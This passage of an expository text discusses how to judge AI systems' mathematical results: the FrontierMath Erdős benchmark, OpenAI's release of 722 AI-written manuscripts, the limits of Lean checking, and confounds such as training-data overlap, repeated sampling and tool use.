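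In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed a benchmark to avoid most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

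Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varying setups. Another 172 completed attempts on the remaining conjectures all failed.

One of the two official successes concerns colouring graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them, so that no two linked points have the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which any finite part can be coloured with two colours after removing a very small number of links. They suspected that some of these graphs would still need infinitely many colours, however small that number was. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if the number is small enough. Its proof removes links in stages until two colours are enough, then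 puts the links back and uses the third colour to fix the conflicts.

Another result, from the additional attempts, settled a question that Erdős first considered in 1931. Take a set of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number N can be in a set of n numbers. He conjectured that the ratio

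N / 2^n

can never fall below some fixed positive value. It is 0.5 for the first set and about 0.44 for the second, and the best known method could bring it down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the ratio can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

Astra had not memorised these answers. Both results contradicted what Erdős had expected, so they could not have come from repeating the expert opinion in the literature. Repeated attempts at the colouring problem also produced different proofs. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that six solutions contained three distinct arguments, although the two solutions of the 1931 problem were essentially the same.

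It is not yet clear whether the proofs contain new ideas, because mathematicians have not fully worked through these five solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom place solutions on a spectrum from copying a known proof, through recombining known techniques, to introducing something new. They caution that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell whether this has happened.

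In a March 2026 interview, Howard said mathematicians had told him that AI solutions to Erdős problems were combinations of closely related known results and not "sparks of insight". Bloom partly agrees, saying that many of the problems AI systems solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But he makes an exception for three famous problems, whose solution he calls a watershed for AI in mathematical research. In May, after Howard's interview, an OpenAI model resolved one of them, the problem of how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

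The failures are weak evidence about extrapolation. Mathematicians had not solved these problems either, so there is no human success to compare them with. Some attempts may also have failed because a proof that is short on paper can be enormous in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance result. Its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

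Bloom fixed the list in advance, so it remains useful for judging later claims. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An unreleased model had produced them during an internal evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On average, a result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

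Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and one family can cover several problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether the failures had anything in common, such as needing techniques far from any in the literature.

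The checking is incomplete. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

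Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still check that the formal argument matches the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code and the paper did not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark reduces the risk of a similar mismatch by fixing the formal statement before any model begins, so a model cannot prove a slightly different one.

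Mathematicians disagree about the quality of the work. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at gave better credit to other mathematicians. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Experts cannot yet judge how original a proof is if they cannot follow it, though it may be correct.

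It is also unclear who chose the problems. Some were very specialised or went against expert opinion, and several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect that the model generated these questions itself. This would be an interesting ability, since finding the right question is often the harder part of research. But a model that generates its own questions could also select ones that its existing methods can answer, which would make the results a poor test of the limits of those methods.

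OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One, if correct, disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how quickly an algorithm can solve a standard logic problem. Hundreds of papers start from this hypothesis. Two of the researchers who proposed it, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are examining the result with a colleague, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they do not want their involvement taken as certification.

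Howard had described Claude's compiler as a kind of average of its training data. Averaging the published opinions about this hypothesis would not have led to the conclusion that it was false. The new algorithm could still be a combination of known techniques, and experts will have to determine whether it is.

After the Navier–Stokes result, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The dispute shows a limit of using open problems as a test. Bloom could confirm that nobody had published a solution to any of his 68 conjectures, but a model might also draw on unpublished work, which outsiders cannot search.

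### What these cases reveal about the network

When a deployed system solves a new problem, there are at least three possible explanations besides extrapolation. One is that its training data may have contained something close to the solution. To test this fairly, a researcher would need to find the training examples most similar to the problem and judge how much the model had to add. Outsiders cannot do this for the leading commercial models.

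Repeated sampling can also make a network look more capable than it is on a typical attempt. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 4,000 problems will solve about 200 of them. A company that publishes those 200 has an impressive list, although the model fails 95% of the time. Repeated attempts at a single problem can have the same effect. Astra proved one of Bloom's conjectures in one of three attempts, and Lean identified the successful proof automatically. As in the dispute over reinforcement learning, a success found this way may be an answer the network very rarely produces.

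Tools can change what the network itself has to do. In one version of the ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra could run code, and it wrote separate programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and moving patrols. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, the models had a computer algebra system, 476,000 mathematics papers and Lean. The papers may not have mattered much, since adding them had made no difference to accuracy in a similar benchmark. Lean was probably more useful, because it let a model test each step and correct its mistakes.

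With a tool that runs code, a model that often picks the wrong next letter in the altered alphabet could instead write a short program that finds k and returns the letter after it. The program would work for any order of letters, so the model would only have to write familiar code.

This is a good solution for someone who needs the right answer, but it makes a deployed system's correct answers weak evidence that training has repaired a badly learned pattern. If the addition network from earlier could use a calculator, it would give 125 for 57 + 68 even if its three faulty carrying rules were still in its weights.
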